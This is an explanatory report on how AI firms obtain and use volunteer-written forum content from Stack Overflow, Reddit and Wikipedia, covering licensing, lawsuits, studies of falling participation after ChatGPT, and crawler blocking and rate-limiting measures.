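# Restricting or Paying for AI Firms' Use of Online Community Content

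## How forum posts reach AI models, and who holds rights in them

AI firms train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text, a good part of it written by volunteers. Programmers answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, people discuss almost any subject on Reddit's user-run boards, and unpaid editors write Wikipedia. In these online communities, or forums, users (the contributors) write, edit, answer questions and moderate, mostly without pay, while a company or foundation (the platform) runs the servers and sets the terms.

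Chatbots can now answer many of the questions that people used to ask on forums, partly because of what contributors wrote there. In response, platforms, contributors and lawmakers have tried or proposed blocking AI firms' access, suing the firms, selling them licences, paying contributors and imposing levies. Each remedy should be judged by whether people keep asking, answering and editing, because a remedy can bring money to a platform's owner even if people stop using the forum.

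### From an answer to a dataset

A programmer who posts an answer on Stack Overflow, part of the Stack Exchange network, owns the copyright in her text and keeps it after posting. She gives the platform a non-exclusive licence, so she can still print the answer in a book or sell it to someone else. The public also gets a licence, on standard terms written by the nonprofit Creative Commons for people who want others to reuse their work. According to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*, version 2.5 of those terms covers posts from before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 covers posts from then until 2 May 2018, and version 4.0 covers everything since. The site records the version for each revision, so an answer written in 2010 and edited in 2019 has one revision under 2.5 and another under 4.0.

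Her answer can be copied by a crawler (or scraper), a program that automatically downloads web pages in bulk. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may fetch, but crawlers can ignore it.

Forum posts can also leave a site in a data dump, a complete archive of its posts that anyone can download. Stack Exchange deposited its dumps with the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, until April 2024. According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, the company then moved the downloads to its own pages, where users must log in and agree to use the file only for "projects that do not include training a large language model". Volunteers continued to publish the archive. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial replacement, is 91.6 gigabytes and contains posts through December 31, 2025.

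Posts also leave forums through APIs, which let software request them in structured form, often with limits or for a price. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that unregistered apps will lose access to Reddit's public API from 12 January 2027 and that the rest of the public API will end in March. By early October, about 14,000 apps had registered.

An AI firm can get forum posts without collecting them from the forum itself. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has crawled the web since its founding in 2007 and gives its archives away. The Pile, an 886-gigabyte training dataset that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combines 22 smaller datasets, including a copy of Stack Exchange. By the time a platform changes its rules, a post may already be in a dozen collections that the platform has never seen.

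### Training and retrieval

An AI firm can use her answer in two different ways. One is training, which means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a large body of text. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) describes the process as copying works in bulk so that the model captures statistical patterns in them, such as how language is structured and basic facts about the world. The model usually has access to the dataset only during this initial phase, and developers can later adapt the model on smaller datasets without the original one. Training on her answer changes many parameters slightly, but no file inside the model corresponds to the answer. Models do sometimes memorise passages closely enough to reproduce them, though Creative Commons calls this generally uncommon.

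Retrieval means fetching a page when a user asks a question, so that the model can use it in its answer. The product can then name the post's author and link to the page, which it can rarely do for a post used only in training.

OpenAI uses separate programs to visit sites. GPTBot collects pages that the company may use for training, OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. A site can refuse GPTBot in robots.txt and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which would keep its links in ChatGPT's search answers while withholding its text from training. If a site admits both bots, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. The company also warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user started the visit. Site owners depend on OpenAI to use the copies only for the purposes it has stated.

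Blocking AI firms today cannot remove a forum's posts from models they have already trained, but it can stop them from using the forum for live answers and from collecting future posts. Withholding future posts matters most where knowledge goes out of date. For example, no existing model has been trained on answers about a bug in next year's release of a programming library, whereas a forum on Latin grammar has much less to withhold. In its suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, Reddit argues that AI companies need a consistent supply of new data to "train and operate their AI products", according to SDNY Blog's *Reddit Sues Perplexity AI and Data Scrapers for “Industrial-Scale” Theft*.

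Some platforms have still tried to get their content removed from models already trained on it. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes the company's data licences, the contracts that give AI firms access to its content, as subscriptions under which a partner that loses access must retrain its models without the data. That duty binds only firms that signed, and outsiders have little way to check whether a former partner has complied. Reddit has asked a court to make Anthropic, the maker of Claude, delete every model and dataset that contains Reddit content, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*.

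Reddit's argument there concerns users who delete their posts. Reddit notifies its licensees of deletions through a "compliance API" so that they can remove the posts from their systems, and it complains that Anthropic never connected to the API. The argument is sound for stored copies and retrieval but weaker for training, since even a paying licensee that removes a deleted post from its dataset will still be running a model trained on that post until the next training run.

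### Two kinds of licence

Stack Overflow and Wikipedia both use the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA). Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* allows anyone to copy and adapt the work for any purpose, including a commercial one. They must credit the author, link to the licence and note any changes. The author may ask for credit under a pseudonym, such as a Stack Overflow username. Anyone who publishes an adaptation must release it under the same licence or a compatible one. No one who shares the work may add legal terms or technical locks that prevent others from using it as the licence allows.

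Under the full legal text of Creative Commons' CC BY-SA licence, the attribution and share-alike conditions apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation of it with the public, so a firm that keeps a copy on its own servers owes no credit for that copy alone. The conditions also don't apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. One such exception is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission after a court weighs four factors. Contributors who use the licence also waive royalties for licensed uses as far as the law allows, including any that a collecting society, which gathers fees for many rightholders, might collect for them.

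How a firm would give credit also depends on how it uses the post. In its guide for developers, Creative Commons suggests that a link to the dataset's source could be enough for training, but that retrieval systems should ideally link to the specific work behind each answer. On the most cautious reading, share-alike would require a firm that publishes a model based on such material to release the model under the same licence. Creative Commons warns that following this advice probably means doing more than the law requires. Whether the licence binds AI training at all depends on unsettled questions of copyright law.

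Most of Wikipedia's text belongs to the volunteers who wrote it, not to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023) records that Wikimedia projects began using version 3.0 of the Creative Commons licence in 2009 and moved to version 4.0 in June 2023. The Foundation offers complete dumps, which people may use for any purpose, including commercial ones, according to Wikimedia's *License information*. AI firms already have permission to copy Wikipedia on the same terms as everyone else, so the Foundation can sell them only a better way of delivering the text.

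Besides the Creative Commons licence, Stack Overflow's terms of service have for some years included a grant that lets the company "commercially exploit" what users post. Many contributors read this as a second licence, free of the attribution requirement, which the company could use to sell data to AI firms. CC BY-SA doesn't rule out a second licence, because it lets an author offer the same work under separate terms. Others think the grant is subject to the Creative Commons terms. People who compared older versions of the terms of service point out that before 2018 the company's own rights extended only to providing the service, so the answer may depend on a post's age.

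The same ambiguity applies to the dispute over the data dump. Users objected that a promise not to train models is the kind of added restriction that CC BY-SA forbids. But that prohibition binds people who use the work under the licence, and the company may not need the licence if it holds separate rights. The penalty for passing the file on for training is also mild, a possible loss of future downloads. The objection is uncertain as a legal argument but stronger as a complaint about a broken understanding, since Stack Overflow still describes an early decision that all user content would be "given back to the community under a Creative Commons license".

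Under Reddit's user agreement, users keep their copyright but license their content to Reddit alone, whereas CC BY-SA gives every reader permission directly from the author. For users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, the licence was "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable" in the version that The Stack quoted in early 2024. Because the licence is sublicensable, Reddit can pass the same rights to customers, choosing who gets them and at what price. By May 2026 the agreement explicitly covered AI. *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) quotes a clause that includes the right to train AI and machine learning models on users' content.

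### Who may object

A contributor's main legal claim rests on copyright, and sometimes on privacy law if a post contains personal information. The platform usually has no copyright claim over users' posts, because in the United States only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, and a forum with a non-exclusive licence is neither. Platforms rely instead on their terms of use and the technical barriers around their servers. Reddit's complaint against Anthropic, for example, alleges breach of contract and unfair competition. Stack Exchange's acceptable use policy forbids automated gathering of content for any use that violates its terms or the content licence, so that clause does not bar a crawler whose operator complies with both.

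| Use of a post | Contributor's possible objection | Platform's possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| A firm without a contract scrapes a Reddit post | Copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies | Breach of the user agreement; evading technical barriers |
| A firm uses a Reddit post under a data licence | Very little, since Reddit may sublicense | None while the firm keeps to the contract |
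| A firm without a contract scrapes a Stack Overflow answer | Missing credit or share-alike, where the licence applies | Breach of the site's terms |
| A firm trains on Wikipedia's public dump | Missing credit or share-alike, where the licence applies | None to the copying itself |

Contributors have the least power when the platform itself sells their posts. After Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to deface or rewrite their old answers. Plagiarism Today's *Is Your Community Selling You Out to AI?* describes one, Ben, who replaced popular answers with a protest message. The site restored the originals and suspended him for seven days. The article wrongly explains this by saying that Stack Overflow "owns" user posts. Ben still held the copyright in his answers, but he had licensed them irrevocably. A contributor in that position can stop writing, which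 is the only response that directly harms the forum.

### The complaints and the responses

The loss of visitors and contributors is the complaint that most directly concerns a forum's survival. A programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot has no reason to open Stack Overflow, so she never sees the unanswered questions she could have solved. Stack Overflow warned in 2024 that AI summaries in search engines were "choking off traffic and attribution". How much participation has fallen, and how much of the fall AI caused, are empirical questions.

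Platforms also complain about server costs, because they pay for the traffic when crawlers request pages in bulk but gain no readers from it. The Wikimedia Foundation has reported rising costs from scraping, and Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots hit its servers more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped.

The remaining grievance is that AI firms charge for products built partly on volunteers' writing without paying for it. Platforms and contributors mean different things by this. Reddit, which reportedly receives $60 million a year from Google, is suing Anthropic for licence fees it did not receive. A long-standing Stack Exchange member, quoted by heise, objected that the company was still selling the data for generative AI and merely wanted to stop AI firms from getting it free.

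Proposals to address AI firms' use of forum posts either limit the firms' access, through technical blocks, lawsuits or copyright and privacy rules, or make them pay, through data licences, payments to contributors or levies. Forums' own bans on AI-written posts, such as the one Stack Overflow imposed on ChatGPT answers in late 2022, are a separate matter because they restrict users and do not stop AI firms from copying posts.

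Platforms often limit access to get paid. Tsai (2024), in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process*, quotes Stack Overflow's announcement that its new data dump rules were meant to put "commercial pressure" on language model makers. Reddit is shutting its public API but keeping its existing data agreements (MediaPost, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*, 2026). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in October 2026 that tightening access further would improve the user experience, help the advertising business and keep out scrapers. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found only two of these three reasons believable and noted that Reddit would not compensate its users.

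AI firms would owe a compulsory levy whether or not a forum could keep their crawlers out, so Wikipedia could stay open to everyone and still, in principle, receive a share.

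## What AI has done to forum participation and costs

Anyone can measure Stack Overflow's loss of questions by querying a copy of its database through a public tool, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, or 0.7% as many, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
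|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions asked each year fell by 39% in the six years to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the number then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

Published counts of Stack Overflow questions for the same month often disagree, probably because moderators and users keep deleting questions and the Data Explorer leaves out deleted ones. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 a Data Explorer query returned 3,314 for that month. July's count fell within about a week from 1,442 to 1,304, the figure in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). Other figures cover only part of a month. The "about 300" in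 Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* apparently covers the first days of January 2026, and the full month came to 2,910.

The fairest comparison uses early counts for both months, which fell 63% in seven months, from 3,862 in December to 1,442 in July. July is the latest full month with an exact published count. By the end of October the site was receiving fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, according to CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026). Older months have had more time to lose questions to deletion, so the fall since 2014 is probably a little steeper than these counts show.

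### Causes older than ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's decline began before people could use AI, so AI can't explain how it started. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* says the decline began around 2014 and sped up from June 2020, and it lists moderators' treatment of users as one cause. Many users found the site unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score. Techzine reported a critic's complaint that moderators mark questions as duplicates to shut down discussion. The 2023 moderators' strike over AI-written posts also disrupted the site. Partly for this reason, Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* warns against attributing everything that happened after 2022 to AI.

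These causes explain the slow decline well but its sudden acceleration poorly. Moderation was strict for years while users still posted more than 1.3 million questions annually. Strict moderation may have made the switch to chatbots easier, though, since beginners who risked having a question closed as a duplicate had more reason to ask a chatbot instead. If so, moderation and AI reinforced each other, and no study can cleanly divide the loss between them.

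### Estimating ChatGPT's share

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change over the same period in similar places that an event affected less. Suppose posting falls by 30% on one site and by 10% on its comparison sites. The 10% presumably reflects things that affected every site, such as holidays. The first site kept 70% of its posts and the comparison sites kept 90%. Since 70 is about 22% less than 90, the event's estimated effect is a fall of about 22%.

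They compared Stack Overflow with four other question-and-answer sites. Two cover programming, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and a Chinese site called Segmentfault, and ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled badly. The data run from January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after. The model is

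log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α(*p*) + λ(*t*) + β × treated(*p*, *t*) + error

where α captures each site's usual size, λ captures whatever moved all the sites in a given week, and "treated" equals one for Stack Overflow after the release and zero otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.163. Since *e* to the power −0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than the comparison implied, averaged over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 it had settled at around 25%.

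The 25% figure covers questions and answers together. Questions alone fell by an average of 10% over six months, though that estimate was less certain, so answers must have fallen by more. This matters because a forum is already failing when people still ask questions but few reply.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate of Stack Overflow's lost posts a lower bound, mainly because ChatGPT probably reached the comparison sites too. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and some mathematics students presumably tried it. The method treats any posts those sites lost to ChatGPT as part of the background trend, so it understates Stack Overflow's loss. Posts written with ChatGPT that got past Stack Overflow's ban would also hide part of the fall in human writing. The effect kept growing, and weekly posts fell from about 60,000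 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024. The researchers did not extend the comparison, because by then capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics.

The method is valid only if posting on all the sites would have followed similar paths without ChatGPT. The researchers checked this by allowing each site its own trend, extending the data back to 2019, and leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites, and the result held each time. The comparison still can't rule out the effect of an event that affected only Stack Overflow in those months. For example, the site banned ChatGPT answers within a week of the release, though that ban was a response to ChatGPT. The moderators' strike can't have contributed because it began in June 2023, after the data ended.

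Other researchers reached similar figures using different methods. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated that posting fell roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Xue and colleagues put the average decline at 14%, rising to 27.9% over time, although an earlier version of their study found only 2.6%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also looked at individuals, using Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers. ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers. The survey recruited people largely through Stack Overflow, so it probably missed many who had already left.

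Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, following 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, question volume was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. Because that trend was already downward, the shortfall is smaller than the fall in the raw count. The study had no comparison sites, so the 80% includes the effects of anything else that went wrong after 2022, such as the strike. This makes the 80% figure better evidence of the decline's size than the 25% figure, but weaker evidence of its cause.

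### Which questions and people went

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in post quality after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that chatbots took more than the dull and repeated questions a forum might be better off without. They measured quality by each post's upvotes minus its downvotes five weeks after it appeared, and the shares of good, neutral and bad posts barely moved. Both new and experienced users posted less. Compared with the other sites, posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, those by people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts by about 22%, and those by people with more than 100 by about 15%. Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, perhaps because an answer that fewer people will see brings less recognition.

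Votes measure what readers like, not how difficult a question is. Han and colleagues had an AI model sort 54,600 Python questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The categories are fuzzy, since four human annotators agreed on only 124 of the 324 questions they labelled, but the code people pasted into their questions also became more complex.

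Gallea found that questions had become more complex and better documented, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). *Beyond Code* (2025) cites Quinn and Gutt for a similar rise in complexity alongside falling engagement. Sharma and Li found more novel questions, up 3.9%. In *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* (2025), Helic and Santos argue that answers written by people are still valuable.

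The rising share of advanced questions is somewhat reassuring about the quality of what remains, but the number of advanced questions can still fall when the total drops this far. Stack Overflow received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and about 3,300 in December 2025. If every language had followed Python's pattern, the number of advanced questions would have dropped by roughly nine-tenths. People now ask fewer hard questions on the site and have almost stopped asking easy ones.

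Participation also fell more on topics that AI models handle better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects, with a correlation of −0.45. Han and colleagues found sharper falls for languages that already had more Stack Overflow questions, although archive size explained only about a quarter of the variation between languages. Basic and intermediate questions quickly lost share among widely used topics, but their change among rare topics was not statistically significant. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI caused much of the fall, because there is no obvious reason strict moderation would drive away Python users faster than Fortran users, while a chatbot trained on far more Python could be expected to do so.

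Newcomers also join forums by asking easy questions, then return with harder ones and eventually answer other people's. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Du and colleagues. Where chatbots were strongest, the proportion of new members who stayed for a year dropped by nearly half after ChatGPT became available, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. Such a forum can look healthy for some time because its regulars still answer questions, and then have nobody to replace them when they leave.

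The evidence on experts is less consistent. Du and colleagues found that the core of regular contributors held steady, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experts posted less within months. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) describes research in which expert contributors left and quality fell. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. An expert who posts half as often is still active, so measures of whether regulars remain will miss some of the damage.

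Most people who use Stack Overflow rarely or never contribute. Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers how often they took part in questions and answers, including by voting or commenting, and found that 31% had never done so and 37.5% did so less than once a year. Only about one in ten took part more than once a month. The forum drew its writers from a much larger group of readers, so each reader it loses slightly reduces the number of future answers.

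### Why Reddit did not follow

Burtch, Lee and Chen, who measured the 20% fall on Stack Overflow, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. They suggested that people go to these communities partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot can't supply. A chatbot can more easily replace exchanges on Stack Overflow, where the rules discourage small talk and favour questions with one correct answer.

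Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied communities to which this social explanation would not apply. They compared monthly posts in 26 communities where people seek facts, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with those in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. To avoid seasonal swings, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the factual communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with statistical uncertainty ranging from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%.

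They then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier placebo dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and the true effect had to be zero. Communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been losing about 18% of their posts a year relative to the hobby groups for at least five years before ChatGPT's launch. Their 18.3% loss after the launch therefore does not show that people were asking ChatGPT instead. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that this kind of drift could have produced every published estimate, including the 25% for Stack Overflow and the 8.3% decline that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for 17 Reddit advice communities.

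The criticism weakens Gao and Hahn's estimate, which compared communities only with themselves a year earlier. It applies less to the Stack Overflow figure, because Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other sites over the same weeks, chose sites where ChatGPT was a poor substitute, and checked for earlier drift. Those were separate websites, so they could still have been following different trends. But since 2023 the fall on Stack Overflow has become far too large for the earlier kind of drift to explain.

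The Reddit result has limits too. Its main study window ends six months after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it, and with 26 communities the study can reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more. In a later window, 2024 and 2025, posting in the factual communities was 24% higher relative to the hobby groups. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute that rise to ChatGPT, because Google had meanwhile signed its licensing deal with Reddit and begun showing AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

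AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through AI-text detectors and found that the AI-written share rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the factual communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even an 8.3% fall in human posts would have required a difference of about 5 points. They found no comparable rise in AI-written comments, but the detectors missed much of the text that newer models wrote as replies, so the evidence that people are still commenting is weaker than the evidence that they are still posting.

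AI in search may even have helped Reddit. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, found that Google's AI Overviews raised comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. An AI answer can also send the searcher to the discussion it draws on. Whether a forum gains or loses from AI seems to depend on what people visit it for and whether the AI product leads them back to it.

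### Wikipedia's readers and servers

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller than Stack Overflow's and have appeared first in readership. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It found the drop after improving its bot detection, which showed that some visits previously counted as human came from bots. Total visits still rose over the same year because, as PPC Land notes, the increase in crawler visits exceeded the loss of human ones. A platform that tracked only total visits could therefore miss a decline in readers.

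The Foundation blamed the 8% fall on generative AI and social media, and especially on search engines that answer questions on the results page. In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington estimated that Google's AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Only some of Wikipedia's readers come from searches, so this loss would explain less than 5 points of the fall. The rest must have other causes, such as people asking chatbots or watching videos instead.

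Other websites seem to have fared worse. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to ordinary search results by 39.8% on searches where they appeared. The Washington estimate covers all of Wikipedia's search traffic, including searches without an overview, so both figures can be right.

Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so when it loses readers, it also loses people who might correct a typo or notice that an article is out of date. So far the damage to editing looks limited. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found only bounded effects on contributions to Wikipedia. Han and colleagues cite work in which growth in both views and edits stagnated, most of all for material that AI models already cover well. An encyclopedia may be less vulnerable than a question site because its editors can contribute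 without waiting for someone to ask a question.

The cost of crawling is easier to attribute to AI firms. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that its bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs collecting Wikimedia's openly licensed pictures for AI models, not from readers.

Bots also accounted for 65% of the most expensive requests to Wikimedia's servers, but only about 35% of page views. The Foundation keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near readers, while requests for rarely read pages have to travel to a central data centre, which costs more. Human readers mostly visit popular pages, whereas crawlers that collect everything also request the obscure ones.

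Crawler traffic takes money and engineers' time away from the people who write Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation has responded with rate limits. The loss of readers is a separate harm. If AI firms paid the full cost of their crawling, Wikipedia could better afford its servers, but students who got their answers from chatbots would still not visit the site.

### Where the lost questions go

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents reported visiting the site less for simple questions, and 70% ask an AI when they need an answer. Another 16% visit more, to check the sources of what an AI told them. The real shift from Stack Overflow to AI is probably larger, because the respondents are people who still fill in the site's survey.

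Replying to reports of Stack Overflow's death, its senior vice-president for community argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Developers may now see Stack Overflow answers inside a coding tool, and the company sells other products built on its archive. This is a fair defence of the company's prospects but a weak defence of the forum, because those answers were still written by people who saw the questions on the site, where fewer than 1,000 questions now appear each month.

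Most of those questions have gone to AI products rather than to a rival forum. A programmer who asks Claude about a Python error has no need to ask on Stack Overflow, whether or not Anthropic has copied the site recently. A limit on training would bring her back only if it made Claude's answers bad enough that she asked people instead.

That condition is hard to meet for easy questions about popular languages, which Stack Overflow has lost most heavily, because existing models have already learned the answers. Withholding new posts would have more effect for recent software and rare tools, where a shortage of public answers may eventually weaken the models anyway. Even then, the forum would regain those questions only if the AI firm couldn't find the answers elsewhere, such as in official documentation or its own users' conversations.

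Limiting retrieval can change an AI product's answers immediately, but the forum may also lose links that would have brought readers. Limiting training has no immediate effect on answers. It can fulfill contributors' wishes or give a platform something to sell, but if the AI product stays just as good, people have no new reason to return to the forum.

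## Blocking, rate-limiting and charging crawlers

A site's defences against AI crawlers range from a robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore, to a server that sends no content until the visitor logs in or pays. Stronger measures keep out more crawlers, but also more of the readers, volunteers and archivists a forum depends on.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

The convention behind robots.txt dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard in 2022. A site puts the file at a fixed address, and compliant crawlers read it before they fetch anything else. A forum that wants to refuse OpenAI's training crawler writes "User-agent: GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next, where the slash stands for the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler not named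 elsewhere in the file. The IETF warns in the standard that these rules do not control access.

Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that 97.4% of robots.txt files contain at least one asterisk rule. A site that wants to admit search engines and refuse AI firms has to name each AI crawler, and new ones keep appearing.

Many sites have done so. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues' audit *Consent in Crisis* found that, within about a year, sites had closed off more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. BuiltWith, which surveys the technology websites use, counted about 3.3 million sites refusing GPTBot in July 2025 and about 5.6 million that December. Part of the rise probably comes from hosting companies that add such rules for their customers, so the increase overstates how many site owners deliberately chose this.

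Researchers who tested three versions of robots.txt found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-marketing tools complied most, search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers fell in between. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI firms, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers distrust robots.txt, but even by its figures, most AI requests obeyed the file.

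Some violations are careless, and others are blamed on the wrong operator because an impostor can use a respectable crawler's name. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation to the IETF, Wikimedia Foundation managers Petrillo and Müller said that large companies don't always know what their own crawlers are doing, and that several teams may collect the same data. They also described operators who crawl links that Wikimedia has explicitly excluded and get around its rate limits.

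### Stating what a crawler may do with a page

A robots.txt rule covers which pages a crawler may visit, but not how the copied pages may be used. A forum might want to let a company index its pages for search but not train on them, and it can't specify this in robots.txt if the company uses one crawler for both. Three projects have tried to fill this gap.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, set up in 2025, has been drafting a shared vocabulary that a site could put in robots.txt or send with each page. In the 2025 drafts, a site could write "train-ai=n" to refuse training while still allowing search. But search is difficult to define. If it includes AI Overviews and similar summaries, a forum that permits search also permits the product that may be replacing visits to the forum.

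In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed a set of signals that attach conditions to AI use. All of them require credit. A site can also ask for a contribution to its own upkeep or to the wider commons, or for a promise that the resulting AI system will be open. These terms suit Wikipedia better than a flat refusal, since its editors want people to reuse their work and object mainly to getting nothing back.

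Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit and several publishers backed at its launch in September 2025, lets websites state commercial terms for the use of their content. A line in a site's robots.txt points to a machine-readable licence file. The file lists permitted uses and a price, which can be a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI product uses the page in an answer.

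These signals work only if AI firms choose to honour them, servers block the crawlers of firms that don't, or courts treat them as binding. Their legal force differs between countries. So far AI firms have had little reason to settle on one signal. In *Key Issues* (2026), its October submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons complained that there was still no agreed standard for opting out and "no respect" for existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed that the EU develop a standard and keep a registry of opt-outs.

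Others oppose the IETF's work itself. In Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble argued that some companies are trying to build their business models into internet standards, at the expense of everyone who gathers public information automatically. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow sites or knock them offline. But a site's stated preference about AI doesn't reduce the load on its server if crawlers ignore it, and researchers who want to behave well may obey a signal meant for AI firms.

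### Slowing crawlers down

A rate limit works without the crawler's consent. The server counts each client's requests over a set period and, once the count passes the limit, returns error code 429, "Too Many Requests", usually with a note of how long to wait before retrying. The Wikimedia Foundation introduced such limits across its APIs in 2026, after AI firms' crawling had raised its costs. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) had reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand was rising especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library.

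The Wikimedia Foundation tightened its robot policy in 2025, for the first time since 2009. On its code and bug-tracking sites, for example, a crawler may make only one request at a time, must wait at least a second between requests, and must pause for 15 minutes after a server error. Tools that run on the Foundation's own hosting services are exempt.

On 2 March 2026 the Foundation announced the API limits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. It explained that about 33% of API requests came from clients it could not identify. It wanted to reduce that share so that it could give people and "mission-oriented traffic" priority. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* gave these limits for the first phase:

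| Who sends the request | Limit in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| A program known only by its internet address | 500 an hour |
| A browser whose user has not logged in | 1,000 an hour |
| A program that logs in | 10,000 an hour |
| Approved bots, clients the Foundation knows, and tools on its own hosting services | None, or very high |

A crawler that requested each of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles once would need about 19 months at 500 requests an hour. If its operator logged in, it would need 29 days. An AI firm that obeys the limits but wants the articles sooner would look for another way to get them, and the Foundation would like it to choose Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid service.

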